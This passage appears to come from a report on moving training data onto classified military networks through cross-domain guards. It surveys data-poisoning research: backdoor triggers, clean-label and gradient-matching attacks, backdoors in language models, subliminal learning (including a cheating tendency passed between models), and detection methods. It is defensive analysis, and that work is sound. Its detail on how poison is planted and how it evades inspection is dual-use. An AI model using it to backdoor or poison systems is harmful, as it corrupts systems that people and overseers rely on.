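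At ten seconds per photograph, one person would need about 278 hours, or seven working weeks, to look at all 100,000. If the supplier sends 5,000 new photographs a week, checking them adds 14 hours to each week's work. An office in a hurry is likely to inspect a sample or rely on the automated filters. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that people are poor at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse when the data is longer or arrives more often.

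### Release and rejection

When a file passes the filters, the guard sends it to the high-side server and records the transfer. If the file fails, enhancement 8 lets the organisation block it, strip or modify the offending part, or quarantine the file. The Australian Signals Directorate also wants guards not to give low-side users security-related feedback about a failure, since an attacker could use rejections to learn the rules.

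This secrecy makes it harder to transfer a dataset. If the guard blocks a photograph but releases its annotation, the training software receives boxes for an image it doesn't have. The contractor may not know which file failed or why, so staff on the Secret network have to check the 200,000 files against a list and ask for replacements through an approved channel.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2025) recommends logging who authorised each transfer, what moved, when, why and how. For Secret and Top Secret systems, it requires staff to verify the logs fully at least once a month. If the office later discovers that a labelling company was compromised, good logs could show which deliveries contained its work, but not which labels were wrong.

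### Why guards use several filters

A guard uses several filters so that a mistake in one does not let an attack through. Suppose two malware scanners each miss 5% of malicious files. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same file only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If they share a faulty component and miss the same files, the figure stays at 5%. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends different platforms, operating systems and software components in larger guards. Enhancement 27 calls for redundant and independent filters for each type of data.

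NIST's *AC-4(30): Information Flow Enforcement* also calls for splitting the filtering among several processes, or separately running programs, to reduce the chance of a single point of failure. If an attacker uses a malicious JPEG to take over the image decoder, for example, they should not also gain control of the program that decides whether to release the data.

These precautions fail if data can go around the filters. Open Security Architecture's *SC-46 Cross Domain Policy Enforcement*, a copy of another NIST control, advises organisations to avoid any logical path between the two network interfaces that bypasses the enforcement mechanism. In a well-built guard, the only route to the Secret network runs through the filters, and a crash stops the transfer. Physical security and staff checks also matter. Enhancement 10 lets privileged administrators switch filters on and off under defined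 conditions, for example to handle a new data type. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that no single person be able to change the whole system.

Adding an independent filter helps only if it has some chance of catching the problem. In the example, neither the yellow square nor the wrong class breaks any automated filter's rules. Each filter misses the altered pair with probability 1, so adding more filters of the same kind doesn't lower the probability that all of them miss it.

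### Moving up and moving down

A guard that carries data in both directions applies different filters to each. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) requires isolated upward and downward paths, with independent security functions for each. One reason is that an attacker may use the upward path to get malicious software onto the high side and the downward path to send back the secrets it collects.

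When data moves up to a more highly classified network, the main aim is to keep out content that could harm that network's systems. When data moves down, the main aim is to prevent disclosure. For example, under Australia's rules for transfers on removable media, staff importing data have to scan it for malicious content and active content, meaning code that can run when someone opens the file. Before staff export data from a Secret system, a trusted source, which may be a person or an approved service, has to review, authorise and digitally sign it. Staff then have to validate the signature, check for unsuitable markings and search all the text for keywords.

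Under these rules, every export from a Secret system needs a review by such a source, but an import needs one only if it fails a security check. The altered photograph and annotation contain no malicious code and would pass, so nobody would have to look at them. An organisation can add its own review for imports, and a guard may have stricter settings, but the rules require neither.

NIST's examples of access policies include Bell-LaPadula, which protects confidentiality, and Biba, which protects integrity. Bell-LaPadula allows information to flow from low to high classification and forbids the reverse. Biba's strict form forbids data from flowing from a less trusted source into a more trusted system. The vehicle-detector transfer satisfies Bell-LaPadula but violates strict Biba unless something has raised the data's integrity on the way. Schema validation and re-encoding justify more trust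 in the files' format, but they don't establish that the labels are correct.

### Raise the Bar, testing and approval

A guard must meet the NSA's requirements, known as Raise the Bar, before it can carry any of this data on a Pentagon network. The requirements cover the design, development, assessment and deployment of cross-domain solutions. Adam says the NSA's cross-domain office updates them every year to reflect new threats and technologies. They apply to all systems that the US government operates and to those developed for sale through its Foreign Military Sales programme.

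Laboratory-based security assessments test the product. A full assessment covers every feature, including those the customer does not plan to use. A delta assessment covers changes since the previous test, and a regression assessment covers fixes for problems found in testing. Adam also lists separate tests for rule sets and for components of the filter pipeline. The vehicle detector's annotation schema would presumably count as a new rule set, while a filter for a new image format might need a larger test.

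AFRL's *X-ARBITOR*, an Air Force Research Laboratory announcement, describes a guard that went through months of laboratory testing before the NSA's office added it to the baseline list of approved products. The guard handles XML and complex files such as PDFs and Microsoft Office documents. Its XML support could probably be used for annotation files, but the announcement does not mention image datasets.

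A site-based security assessment then tests the guard where it will operate, or where staff configure it before installing it in a weapon system. A guard that passed laboratory testing can still be unsafe if somebody connects it incorrectly or turns off a filter.

DoDI 8540.01, *Cross Domain Policy*, is the Pentagon instruction on authorising and deploying cross-domain systems. Under the approval process Adam describes, the military can deploy a guard only if it is on the NSA's baseline list. An office first confirms that it needs a cross-domain connection, then chooses and documents a solution, has the installed system validated, and monitors it afterwards. The guard needs re-accreditation every year. DISA's *Connection Process Guide* gives the detailed steps, and Adam's later briefing cites version 6.1, from August 2023. Connections to the most sensitive intelligence networks and special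 access programmes may follow a different process.

The approval applies to the guard and its connection. Testers can confirm that the guard enforces the annotation schema, for instance by sending it a file with a sixth class and checking that it rejects the file. The public descriptions of these tests do not suggest that anyone also checks whether the labels are correct.

The detailed requirements are not public. The NSA keeps its library of cross-domain standards and guidance on Intelink, a government information-sharing service with separate unclassified, Secret and Top Secret versions. Even the unclassified portal requires a government identity card. Adam names several documents that are available only there:

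- *Cross Domain Solution (CDS) Design and Implementation Requirements*, which contains the Raise the Bar rules
- *Security Assessment of Cross Domain Solutions*, which describes the laboratory and site tests
- *Cyber One-Way Taps Technical Requirements*, which covers diodes and similar devices
- *CDS Development and Testing Environment Security Requirements*, which covers the networks on which developers build and test guards

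The NSA could have added requirements for machine-learning data to these documents without the public knowing. The published briefings do not mention any.

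## How can poisoned training data look harmless?

The yellow square and the false "cargo_truck" label passed every automated filter in the guard, but a person who saw the label drawn on the photograph could still have caught them. Other kinds of poisoning are harder for a person to notice. In some experiments, all the labels are correct and the pixel changes are too faint to see. In others, the training data consists entirely of three-digit numbers.

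Most of the image research predates 2025 and concerns classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. Recent studies of detectors are a better guide to the vehicle detector's weaknesses, but there are fewer of them.

### Wrong labels

An adversary who controls the labels can simply change them, without knowing anything about the model.

Poisoning that makes a model fail on a whole class is hard to hide. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg describe an earlier experiment in which an attacker poisoned 10% of the training data and made the model misread one class 99% of the time. They expected a validation set to expose the attack, because it would include ordinary pictures of that class. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of poisoned object detectors for military use, also predicts that thorough testing would reveal a class that always fails.

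The vehicle detector has less protection than this suggests, because the contractor that labelled the training images also labelled the validation set. If the adversary changed "tank" to "cargo_truck" in both sets, a detector that classified those tanks as trucks would match the validation labels and score well. The program office would discover the problem only by testing on images that someone else had labelled.

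Even an independent validation set can miss a very small change. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes the simplest case, in which an attacker who wants the model to misread one particular picture adds it to the training set with the wrong label. The model memorises the picture. The model's overall score barely changes, but anyone who opens the file can see that the label is wrong.

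### A visible patch with a changed label

A backdoor extends this to every picture that contains a trigger. Suppose the detector has learned to give ordinary tanks a probability of 0.9 for "tank". On a tank with a yellow square and the label "cargo_truck", the class part of the loss is at least $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$, which is high. Training could lower it by making the detector call all tanks trucks, but that would raise the loss on thousands of correctly labelled tanks. Only the square distinguishes the altered images, so training can lower the total loss most easily by associating the square with "cargo_truck".

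In the classic demonstration, by Gu and colleagues, the attacker trained the model for a customer and could add images, change labels and adjust the training settings, as long as the finished model scored well on the customer's validation set. An intruder on a contractor's network would have less power.

The first target was a classifier of handwritten digits, and the trigger was a few bright pixels in the corner of the image. The attack worked even when marked images made up only 10% of the training set. In one version, the model misread more than 99% of marked digits, but its error rate on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a model trained only on clean data.

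They then trained a traffic-sign detector on 8,612 American road photographs. They pasted a trigger the size of a Post-it note onto images of stop signs and labelled those signs as speed limits. The table gives the results for three triggers.

| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
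| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The average accuracy would probably satisfy the customer. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 percentage points with the bomb trigger, so a customer who checked each class separately might become suspicious.

The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office. The detector classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used only one sign and one photograph, but it showed that a trigger pasted into image files can also work as a physical object.

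The backdoor partly survived further training. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored model on clean Swedish signs, as an office might do with a model from a public repository. The new model scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on marked ones. A model without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

### Recent results on object detectors

A backdoored object detector can fail in more ways than a classifier. *ODPure* (2026) lists three: the detector can draw the right box but name the wrong class, miss the marked object, or report a "ghost" object where there is none. On a drone, the second failure would hide a marked tank, and the third could report vehicles in an empty field. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, also describes attacks that hide objects from detectors.

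Recent studies suggest that these attacks are harder to make reliable than early results implied. According to *BadDet+* (2026), existing attacks that mislabel or hide objects have limited practical effect and sometimes fail even when the attacker poisons a much larger share of the data. *BadDet+* concludes that data poisoning alone is insufficient. If that holds generally, an adversary who can alter files on the contractor's network but cannot influence how the program office trains the detector is at a serious disadvantage.

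The adversary may also have altered too few images. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports an attack triggered by the relative position of two ordinary objects. It worked only when poisoned examples made up more than 0.9% of the training set, which would be more than 900 images in the vehicle-detector example. The adversary altered 100. That threshold applies to one attack, and another trigger might need fewer images.

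*AutoDetect* warns against applying findings about classifiers directly to detectors, partly because an attacker can target the position of the bounding box as well as the class. Many earlier attacks also assume that the attacker can add invisible noise to the data, so the paper studies visible patches instead.

### Correct labels and feature collision

In clean-label poisoning, every altered image has the label a careful person would give it, so the attacker needs no control over the labelling. Shafahi and colleagues based an early version on a property of neural networks that they called feature collision.

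The early layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer uses these to choose a class. Two pictures that look quite different to a person can have nearly identical features. The attacker chooses a target $t$, the picture that the model should misread, and a base $b$, an ordinary picture from the class that the model should mistake it for. The attacker then searches for a poison image $p$:

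$$p = \underset{x}{\operatorname{arg\,min}} \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta \, \|x - b\|^2$$

- $\operatorname{arg\,min}_x$ means the picture $x$ for which the sum is smallest.
- $f(x)$ and $f(t)$ are the features of the candidate picture and the target. The first term is the squared distance between the two lists, and it is small when the network gives both pictures similar features.
- $\|x - b\|^2$ is the squared distance between the pixels of the candidate and those of the base. It is small when a person would see little difference.
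- $\beta$ sets how much the second term counts. A larger value keeps the poison closer to the base picture.

In an invented example with $\beta = 0.25$, the unaltered base has a feature distance of 100 and a pixel distance of 0, for a total of 100. A copy of the target has a feature distance of 0 and a pixel distance of 5,000, for a total of $0 + 0.25 \times 5{,}000 = 1{,}250$. A faintly altered base is a compromise, with distances of 4 and 10, and its total of $4 + 0.25 \times 10 = 6.5$ is lower than both.

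A person looking at the poison sees the base picture and gives it the base class's label. During training, the last layer adjusts its boundary between the classes so that the poison falls on the base side. The target has nearly the same features as the poison, so it often ends up on that side too.

The attacker in these experiments knew the network and its weights but not the training data, which is plausible when a developer starts from a public model, as many do. In the first experiment, Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a public model to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 clean pictures and one poisoned picture. They ran this 1,099 times with a different target each time, and the model always misclassified the target. Accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%.

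The conditions favoured the attacker. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could learn the poison without misclassifying the other examples. The researchers say that a 100% success rate is not generally possible.

When the researchers let all the layers train, a single poison failed. The early layers changed until the poison's features resembled those of its own class again and no longer matched the target's. The researchers then used 50 poisons made from different base pictures, with the target faintly overlaid on each at 30% opacity. This worked about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a public collection of images only 32 pixels wide, and such an overlay is often hard to recognise at that size.

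### Gradient matching

Feature collision loses most of its effect when a developer trains a network from random weights. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, developed a clean-label attack for that case. The gradient sets the direction in which each training step moves the weights. If the attacker could place the target in the training set with the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$, its gradient would push the weights towards the mistake. The attacker instead alters $P$ correctly labelled images so that together they push in nearly the same direction:

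$$\nabla_w L(t,\, y_{\text{adv}}) \approx \frac{1}{P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_w L(x_i + \Delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The left side is the push that the mislabelled target would give the model. On the right, each $x_i$ is an ordinary image, $\Delta_i$ is the small change to its pixels, and $y_i$ is its correct label. The two sides need not match exactly, because the method only aligns their directions. As the model learns the correct labels for the altered images, it therefore also learns to misclassify the target.

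The strongest result came from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The attack altered 0.05% of them and changed no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. ResNet-18, a standard network, was trained from random weights on the altered collection and misread the target 80% of the time. Geiping and colleagues note that targeted attacks like this do not noticeably lower a model's validation accuracy.

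Their attacker knew which type of network the victim would use but not its starting weights or the order of the training images. The attacker needed only the images to be altered and a trained model of the same type, not the whole training set. The attacker's knowledge matters, as a comparison on CIFAR-10 shows. Each attack changed 1% of the training images, and the table gives the share of trials in which the trained model made the intended mistake.

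| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Clean-label backdoor from 2018 | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor from 2019 | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Gradient matching, made with one ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Gradient matching, made with six models of three types | 49% | 38% | 35% |

When the attacker prepared the images with ResNet-18 and the victim trained a VGG11, the attack rarely worked. Preparing the images with several types of network restored most of the lost success rate. The researchers also tested the attack on Google's commercial AutoML service without knowing what network it used. With larger pixel changes, the wrong class was the model's top prediction in one run out of five and among its top five predictions in every run. According to *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019), earlier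 clean-label attacks had worked only when the attacker knew the victim's model completely.

Routine processing can weaken the attack. Developers usually shift, crop and flip training images at random. On CIFAR-10, these changes cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5% when the attacker had not planned for them, but the rate was 91% when the attacker had. A guard's re-encoding might have a similar effect, at least until attackers planned for it.

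### Clean labels with a trigger

Poison Frogs and gradient matching make a model misclassify a picture that the attacker chose in advance. An army trying to hide its tanks would benefit more from a trigger that works on any tank. An attacker can plant such a trigger without changing labels, but this usually takes more poisoned data.

The attacker adds the trigger to pictures that already belong to the class the attacker wants the model to report, such as trucks with yellow squares that people correctly label as trucks. Because the network can learn to recognise those trucks by their shape, it is less likely to learn the square. One solution, described in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), is to distort the truck pictures slightly so that their ordinary features are less useful. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021),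 one early attack altered 20% to 30% of the pictures in the chosen class. If the vehicle dataset had 20,000 truck images, that would be 4,000 to 6,000 images.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) likewise reports that, in later work, clean-label backdoors need more poison and succeed less often than backdoors that change labels. Attackers now need less knowledge, though. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) needed only representative examples of the class that the attacker wants the model to report. They say that their trigger also works in the physical world. An adversary could easily find the pictures of trucks needed to attack the vehicle detector this way.

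*Attacking by Aligning* (2023) applied the method to object detectors. The attacker changes a share of the training images, leaves every box and class name alone, and knows nothing else about the training. The aim is a detector that performs about as well as a clean one on ordinary images but misses objects, or detects ones that aren't there, when the trigger appears. This attack most closely matches the case of someone who can alter photographs on a supplier's network before the contractor labels them. It would also apply if cleared staff did the labelling on the high side.

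### Ordinary objects as triggers

A trigger can also be something already in the picture. The attacker then doesn't need to alter any pixels, so inspecting the image files won't reveal an edit.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven everyday objects as triggers. An earlier study with eyeglasses and sunglasses had produced mixed results on a small set of images. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) searched existing collections such as ImageNet for objects that often appear together. It relabelled the pictures it found, and models trained on them behaved like models trained on images that researchers had staged by hand.

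For the vehicle detector, the trigger might be a shipping container beside a tank. Someone who labels images for the contractor could mark tanks near containers as "cargo_truck" and label all other tanks correctly. A crowd worker who can only draw boxes and choose classes could carry out this attack, but not the one with the yellow square. The mistakes would look like carelessness unless somebody noticed that the mislabeled tanks were all near containers.

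In *CIS-BA*, the attacker changed or removed the labels of objects that stood in a certain relation to each other but could not insert new examples, so the attack depended on what the collection already contained. If only 300 of the 100,000 vehicle images showed a tank near a container, the attacker could use at most 300 images to plant the backdoor, and a single labeller would see only some of those.

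### Do the results apply to overhead and radar images?

Public experiments that poison the training data of overhead or radar image models appear to be rare, so the evidence that poisoning would work on a military model comes mostly from other kinds of images. The bigger differences between military models and those tested are in how they get their images and what they have to do with them. Dataset size seems to be less of an obstacle, since gradient matching worked on a dataset of more than a million photographs.

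Attacks on a single chosen picture would be hard to use against a drone. The experiments tested the model on the same image the attacker had selected, but nobody can predict the exact angle, height and light of a drone's photograph of a tank. A physical trigger avoids this problem but has to be large enough to show up in the photograph. At 30 centimetres per pixel, the four-pixel-wide square on the tank's roof is 1.2 metres wide. From twice the height, the same camera would show it two pixels wide.

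Synthetic aperture radar builds a grey, speckled image from reflected microwaves, so a painted square might not appear in it at all. An attacker would more likely need something that changes the reflection, such as a piece of metal.

*SRAW-Attack* (2026) found that classifiers trained on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles, relied more on the background than on the vehicle. The study altered images shown to trained models and did not poison any training data. A model that relies on the background might easily learn a trigger placed there, but this is an untested guess.

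### Does more clean data dilute the poison?

Many of the image studies report poison as a share of the training set. For language models, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of altered examples an adversary needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, rather than rising in proportion to it.

They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch. The larger models received proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

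The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was no safer, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models to answer harmful requests after a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate. The models still behaved normally without the trigger. Here the attacker controls part of the fine-tuning data, which Souly and colleagues say developers often gather from outside contractors. They add that how feasible it is to infiltrate those contractors is less well studied.

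If detectors behaved the same way, the program office would gain no safety by buying another 900,000 images to dilute the adversary's 100. The study does not show that they do, because it covers only language models and a few simple behaviours. According to the study, more complex backdoors might need more data. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. The study did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

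*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether the effect of poisoned data survives later training. It inserted poisoned comments into the public discussions that models learn from. The comments favoured one name over another and used no trigger. When they made up 0.1% of the tokens, a small model chose the favoured name 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. This is reassuring for larger models, but a shifted preference may fade more easily than a backdoor.

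The share of poison does matter for general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became on clean text as the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ of their training data grew. The damage $\Delta$ roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. With $a = 2$, the value their theory gives for smooth, well-behaved cases, a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. Their own models gave values of $a$ that were not whole numbers. Since they did not measure backdoors, their result is compatible with that of Souly and colleagues. An adversary who wants to ruin a model has to poison a noticeable share of the data, and one who wants a hidden behaviour may not.

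### Subliminal learning

Poisoned data can teach a model behaviour that the data has no visible connection to. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

The experimenters instruct one language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal. They then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers and discard answers that contain anything other than numbers and separators. This filter works much like a guard's schema check. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists, 10,000 of them in the experiments by Nief and colleagues. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the teacher's, although no animal appears in its training data.

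The teacher and student models generally have to start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether a liking for cats, dogs or tigers would pass between two model families, OLMo and Qwen, and it did not transfer in either direction. This suggests that the numbers carry small traces of the teacher's weights, which affect a student with different weights differently, rather than a message that any reader could decode.

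*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work that traced much of the signal to rare positions in the lists where teachers with different traits would have chosen different numbers. When the experimenters excluded those positions from training, most of the effect disappeared.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect too fragile to be a dependable channel. It appeared when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. For a block of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a rank-8 add-on has 16,000 adjustable numbers, while full fine-tuning adjusts a million. The effect was strongest at an intermediate rank and vanished with full fine-tuning. It also generally disappeared when the student's instructions in testing differed from those in training. In one case, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with matching instructions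 and 12.9% with none, against 8.9% before training. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) also cites a finding that the trait disappears when the instructions change.

Later work shows that number sequences can pass on more than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student on 90,000 number sequences from the teacher that contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none of those with men's names. In another test, the teacher was inclined to cheat at chess. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

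These results do not settle the dispute. The students again used LoRA, so it remains unclear whether the effect would survive full fine-tuning. In the French and chess tests, the students also received the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each position, which an ordinary text file does not contain. In a third experiment, on predicting the output of a small random network, the students learned the skill from the probabilities but not from plain text. In a fourth, on counting letters, training on plain text raised accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

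This method probably wouldn't work on the vehicle detector, because people draw the boxes in its training images and it shares no starting weights with a language model. A program office would come closer to the experiments' conditions if it used one copy of a commercial language model on the low side to write training examples, then used those examples to fine-tune another copy on the Secret network. If the low-side copy had a backdoor, the examples might pass it on, even after a filter had removed every suspicious word.

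## Can inspecting a dataset reveal that it has been poisoned?

Inspection has a fair chance of catching crude poison but is much less likely to catch subtle poison. In the vehicle-detector example, the program office has 100,000 images and does not know that an adversary altered 100 of them. It can compare hashes, recompress the images, have people look at them, or search for statistical patterns.

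### Hashes and signatures

Hashes and signatures can expose only changes made after they were computed. If the supplier had signed every photograph before sending it to the contractor, the office could have checked the contractor's copies against those signatures and found all 100 yellow squares. This works only if the contractor did not also crop or recompress the photographs for ordinary reasons, because that would change the hashes too. The supplier's signatures would not cover the labels, which did not exist yet. A dishonest supplier could also have altered the photographs before signing them.

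### Re-encoding and resizing

A guard that re-encodes photographs may damage poison without revealing that it was there. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and many invisible triggers consist of such detail.

Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, compressed both clean and poisoned pictures before training classifiers on them, as a supplier might compress a dataset before sending it. On CIFAR-10, a trigger hidden in fine detail then worked on 12.5% of marked pictures, while one that slightly warps the picture still worked on 77.6%. Zeng and colleagues' clean-label trigger worked on 17.3% of marked traffic signs.

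Attackers can prepare for compression. When the attacker controlled how the images were first compressed, the fine-detail trigger worked 94.9% of the time and the trigger from Zeng and colleagues worked 50.3% of the time. Li and colleagues also designed a trigger to survive compression. The adversary in the vehicle-detector example does not control the guard's settings, so the closest test is the one in which the researchers compressed the images again as ordinary JPEGs. The table gives the share of marked traffic signs that the model misread.

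| JPEG quality | Fine-detail trigger, protected during the first compression | Trigger designed for compression (two patterns) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (low) | 10.8% | 73.3% and 79.6% |
| 75 (usual) | 17.9% | 88.9% and 95.7% |
| 90 (high) | 25.6% | 96.6% and 97.1% |

The figures come from pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels and may not apply to drone photographs, but they suggest that re-encoding stops careless attackers more reliably than careful ones.

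Compression does even less against a visible trigger such as the yellow square. Halving each photograph's width and height would not remove the square either, because it would shrink in proportion to the vehicles. *BadDet+* tested JPEG compression on the images that a backdoored object detector receives in use. Compression weakened the backdoor somewhat but did not remove it, and the settings that weakened it most also made the detector noticeably worse at detecting ordinary objects.

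### Reviewing a sample by eye

Suppose a reviewer opens 500 images chosen at random, and recognises every poisoned image that comes up. Each image has a 0.1% chance of being poisoned, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{500} \approx 0.39$$

If the reviewer recognises only one poisoned image in ten, the chance of a catch per image falls to 0.01%:

$$1 - (1 - 0.001 \times 0.1)^{500} \approx 0.05$$

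The table extends this to larger samples, at ten seconds per image.

| Images checked | Time | Chance of a catch if the reviewer recognises all poison | Chance if the reviewer recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.4 hours | 39% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 8 hours | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 83 hours | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 278 hours | 100% | Over 99.9% |

A reviewer should recognise nearly every case in which an obvious tank is labelled "cargo_truck". A day's work would then probably be enough to find one, which would give the office reason to examine everything the same labeller or contractor had handled.

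Clean-label poison, in which the altered images are correctly labeled, is closer to the last column. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected the results of 16 attacks. The annotators missed more than 86% of the clean-label poisoned images, close to chance. The last column may be too optimistic, because it assumes that a reviewer misses images at random. If an alteration is too faint for anyone to see, looking at more images does not help.

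### How statistical detection works

Statistical detection looks for images that a model treats differently from others with the same label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed an early method for doing this. It takes six steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect dataset, poison included.
2. Run every image with a given label through the model and record its features from a late layer.
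3. Average the features for that label and subtract the average from each image's features.
4. Find the direction in which the remaining numbers vary most, called the top singular vector.
5. Give each image a score for how far it lies from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

If $f(x_i)$ is the feature list of image $i$, $\bar f$ is the average and $v$ is the direction, the score is

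$$s_i = \big( (f(x_i) - \bar f) \cdot v \big)^2$$

The method relies on the poison strongly affecting the model. Because only the yellow square leads the model to classify a marked tank as a truck, training makes the square stand out in the features, and the marked tanks end up on one side of the truck class.

In one test, Tran and colleagues added 500 pictures of aeroplanes, each with one altered pixel, to the "bird" class of CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 pictures per class. A model trained on this data misread 89.8% of aeroplanes marked the same way. Their detection method removed all but seven of the 500 poisoned pictures. After retraining, the model misread 1.5% of marked aeroplanes, compared with 1.2% for a model trained only on clean data.

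The method also has a mathematical guarantee. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of a class, let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average features of its clean and poisoned images, and let $\sigma$ be a limit on how widely either group spreads in any one direction. The scores separate almost all the poison from the clean images if

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

If a tenth of a class is poisoned, the condition requires the two averages to be at least $\sqrt{60} \approx 7.7$ times $\sigma$ apart. If the adversary adds 100 tank images to the vehicle dataset's 20,000 truck images, the poisoned share is about 0.5% and the required distance rises to about 35 times $\sigma$. The method can succeed at smaller distances, but Tran and colleagues mainly tested it with 250 or 500 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, a much larger share.

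### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also started by training a model on the suspect data. They recorded the last hidden layer's outputs for each image, reduced them to ten numbers, and split the images in each class into the two groups that best fit those numbers.

The software always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the inspector must decide whether either is poisoned. The most reliable test was to train another model without one of the groups and use it to classify the images in that group. If the group contains the 100 mislabelled tanks, the new model should classify most of them as tanks, contradicting their labels. If it contains only unusual trucks, the model should classify most of them as trucks.

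The method sorted 99.97% of handwritten digits correctly when 10% of each class was poisoned. In a traffic-sign test with a Post-it trigger, it sorted every image correctly with 15% or 33% poisoned. Chen and colleagues could not plant the traffic-sign backdoor with 10% or less, so that test does not show how the method handles the much smaller shares an adversary would prefer. If only 0.5% of a class is poisoned, the method might split the class by a larger natural difference, such as light and dark vehicles.

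Subtler attacks have defeated both methods. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports that clustering does not separate the images well when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried spectral signatures on clean-label poison, with 100 poisoned pictures among 800. The detector was told which class to search and flagged 135 pictures. In most of the tests, none of those were poisoned.

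### Why a guard does not do this

Both methods need a model trained on the data, because poison is hard to detect in raw pixels. When Chen and colleagues clustered raw images of digits with 10% poison, accuracy was 58.6%, compared with 99.97% for their model-based method. Tran and colleagues tried their method directly on the images and found the signal too weak.

To use these methods, a guard would have to hold all 200,000 files, train a detector on them and compare the results across each class before releasing anything. It would also need powerful processors and new software. Statistical detection is more practical for the program office, which can run it on the Secret network after the transfer. The detection model may contain the backdoor, but the office can discard that model.

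The office would have to adapt the methods first, because they were designed for classifiers that give each picture one label. It could cut out every labelled box and treat it as a separate picture. That would not help if the adversary had deleted the boxes around some vehicles to teach the detector to miss them, because those vehicles would not be cut out.

### Attackers who adapt

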